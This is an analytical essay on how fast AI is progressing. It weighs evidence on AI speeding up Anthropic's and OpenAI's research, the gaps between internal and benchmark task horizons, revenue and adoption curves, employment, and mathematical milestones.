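The index's interval, 1.5 to 2.8, is too wide to show whether AI has sped up Anthropic's research by more or less than a factor of two. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling of the pace to define "dramatic" acceleration. Earlier estimates were close to two. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) recounts that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A fuller report that it kept private gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in that report.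 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

News reports broadened the finding. AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, without limiting the claim to well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, keeps that limit and warns that the result may not carry over to more complex real-world work.

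Google came to a different conclusion about its own research. Its October safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people were still involved. Google may get less help from AI than Anthropic does. But the two assessments also addressed different questions, so both could be right.

### From faster progress to faster researchers

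If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more, because their work is only one of the inputs. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which the pace of discovery is proportional to the square root of labor times the square root of computing power for experiments. With the same computing power, doubling the pace takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra adds that the easy ideas run out sooner when research goes faster, and gives a very uncertain estimate of ten times the labor. Anthropic's employees informally report about 12 times.

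The match between 10 and 12 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the programmers in METR's trial were wrong even about whether AI had made them faster or slower. In its May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions, and noted that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

Counting code avoids relying on people's impressions. Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study of time horizons, argues that the number is still informative. Kwa (2026) calculates that if each line is as good as before, standard economic models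 imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree.

How much research output rises with the amount of code depends on how important code is to research. If output rose with the square root of the amount of code, eight times as much code would give 2.8 times the output. If it rose with the cube root, output would only double. In both cases, research output would grow more slowly than the amount of code.

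METR's guess that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the acceleration is also disputed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, but researchers also use compute to test ideas before the final training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers have become faster has a strong incentive to buy more of this compute. He models progress as proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so if both inputs double, progress doubles and compute provides 45 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Allowing for the extra compute, he puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

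This is partly a matter of how credit is assigned, because someone could also credit AI with the chips that Anthropic bought to keep its faster researchers busy. It still matters in practice, because if the acceleration needs ever more chips as well as better AI, it can slow down when money or chips run short.

### Twelve minutes or a working week

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization had 3.1 workdays of running time for every workday of human labor. The ratio had been below one before June, so it at least tripled in under three months. The median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices.

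These figures measure how quickly people adopted a tool, and OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much. As agents take over some tasks, the tasks they can't do take up more of a researcher's time and limit the overall pace. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of what agents produced. Researchers were running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power.

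OpenAI also measures how often its agents succeed. A program reads the records of researchers' sessions, estimates how long each task would have taken a person and determines whether the agent completed it. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports a 46 percent success rate in November for tasks that take researchers two to four hours.

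To compare such figures from OpenAI and Google with the benchmark trend, Naam estimated the models' time horizons from their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80 percent success, his estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. The strongest models available on September 1 had an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours, which was 133 times OpenAI's and 177 times Google's. Those ratios put the internal horizons at about 12 and 9 minutes.

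Part of this 133-fold gap comes from comparing horizons at an 80 percent success rate. If OpenAI's agents complete 46 percent of tasks that take two to four hours, their 50 percent horizon is probably two or three hours. GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon on tasks with clear answers is about 40 hours, so the gap at that success rate is about 13- to 20-fold, which is still large.

Naam discusses the objection that some real requests are impossible. A file may be missing, or the researcher's idea may not work. Benchmarks would exclude such tasks, but even a few of them greatly shorten the 80 percent horizon. The table applies METR's S-curve, with impossible requests added, to a model whose benchmark horizons are 40 hours at 50 percent and 8 hours at 80 percent, about the ratio METR found.

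| Impossible requests | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| none | 40 hours | 8 hours |
| 15% | 26 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 19% | 23 hours | 15 minutes |
| 20% | 22 hours | none |

If 19 percent of requests are impossible, the 80 percent horizon shrinks to about the length Naam found at OpenAI, even though the model is as capable as before. But its 50 percent horizon is still 23 hours, far longer than the two or three hours at OpenAI. Impossible requests could therefore explain most of the gap at 80 percent but only a small part of the gap at 50 percent.

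The rest may come from whose working time counts. METR times people who are new to the code. If OpenAI's program estimates how long a task would take a researcher who already knows the project, the gap METR found between its contractors and its own staff would be about the right size to explain it. This is a guess, because OpenAI describes the estimate only as the time a human would take. Many successful tasks also needed human help, while METR's models work alone, and that difference would have the opposite effect.

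Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. This slower growth matters more than the size of the gap, because a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. But if most failures come from impossible or badly described requests, the 80 percent horizon mostly reflects how common those requests are, and it could stay flat even as the agents improved. Researchers also give agents harder work as they get better, which holds the success rate down. A series of 50 percent horizons for a fixed mix of tasks would be a better test.

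Naam is still right that people shouldn't read a benchmark horizon as the length of job that agents finish in an ordinary working day, but his ratios are a much less reliable measure of how much the benchmarks exaggerate.

### Revenue, adoption and jobs

Among economic series, AI companies' revenue looks most like an exponential. Todd finds that the combined revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annualized rate of eightfold in the first months of 2026. The doubling time fell from about seven months to five and then four. The line looks nearly straight on a logarithmic chart, but the rising growth rates suggest super-exponential growth.

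This did not require either of the two main companies to grow at a faster rate. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold, so the growth rate of the total rose as Anthropic's share increased. The table shows the effect with invented starting values.

| Year | Company A (3.5× a year) | Company B (10× a year) | Total | Growth of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
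| 0 | 10 | 1 | 11 | |
| 1 | 35 | 10 | 45 | 4.1× |
| 2 | 123 | 100 | 223 | 4.9× |
| 3 | 429 | 1,000 | 1,429 | 6.4× |

Two steady exponentials add up to a curve that bends upward even on a logarithmic axis. The total's growth rate can approach tenfold a year but never exceed it, so the acceleration ends once Company B accounts for nearly all of the total.

Revenue is also price multiplied by quantity, and the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling five- to tenfold a year. If the price of some kind of work falls tenfold and customers buy five times as much of it, revenue halves while AI does five times the work. Todd expects that where price and value differ, price will usually be lower, because free open models force companies to compete. But a company can also multiply its revenue by selling last year's model to more customers, without improving it.

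Business adoption can't stay exponential for long, because the share of companies that use AI has a ceiling, as a benchmark score does. Surveys of whether a company uses AI at all also count a firm that drafts an occasional email with it the same as one that runs its whole customer service on it. The figures from inside OpenAI avoid both problems because they measure the hours that agents work, which have no such ceiling, but OpenAI is among the least typical companies.

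Employment is a worse guide still, because it may not move in one direction as AI improves. Suppose an agency employs 100 translators, and AI lets each of them do twice as much. The agency needs only 50 translators if orders stay the same, but 150 if it halves its prices and orders triple. Interest rates and the wider economy also affect employment. So even if AI clearly caused employment in an occupation to fall, that would not by itself show whether AI was improving steadily or faster and faster.

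### What mathematical results can show

Mathematics avoids some of these complications. A proof's correctness doesn't depend on its price or how many companies use it, and a model can't have memorized a published solution to an unsolved problem. The proof that solutions of the forced Navier–Stokes equations can blow up is therefore strong evidence of the level AI systems have reached. These equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute made their behavior one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, after specialists had worked on it for decades.

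The result also shows that AI had reached that level by a certain date, without relying on any scale of capability. Calculating a rate of improvement would require measuring the distance between this result and earlier ones, such as solving school competition problems, and mathematicians have no unit for that distance. The number of years a problem stayed open can't serve as the unit, because some problems stay open because few people work on them.

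Suppose AI reaches one new milestone a year for four years. If all four count equally, the running total is 1, 2, 3 and 4, which is linear. If each counts twice as much as the one before, the total is 1, 3, 7 and 15, which looks exponential. If each counts half as much, it is 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, which levels off. The milestones and their dates are the same in all three cases.

Counting solved problems without weighting them doesn't help much in measuring the pace, because the count depends on how many problems people try and how much they spend. GPT-6 Astra's count of solved Erdős problems rose from two to five when Epoch AI spent more, without any change to the model.
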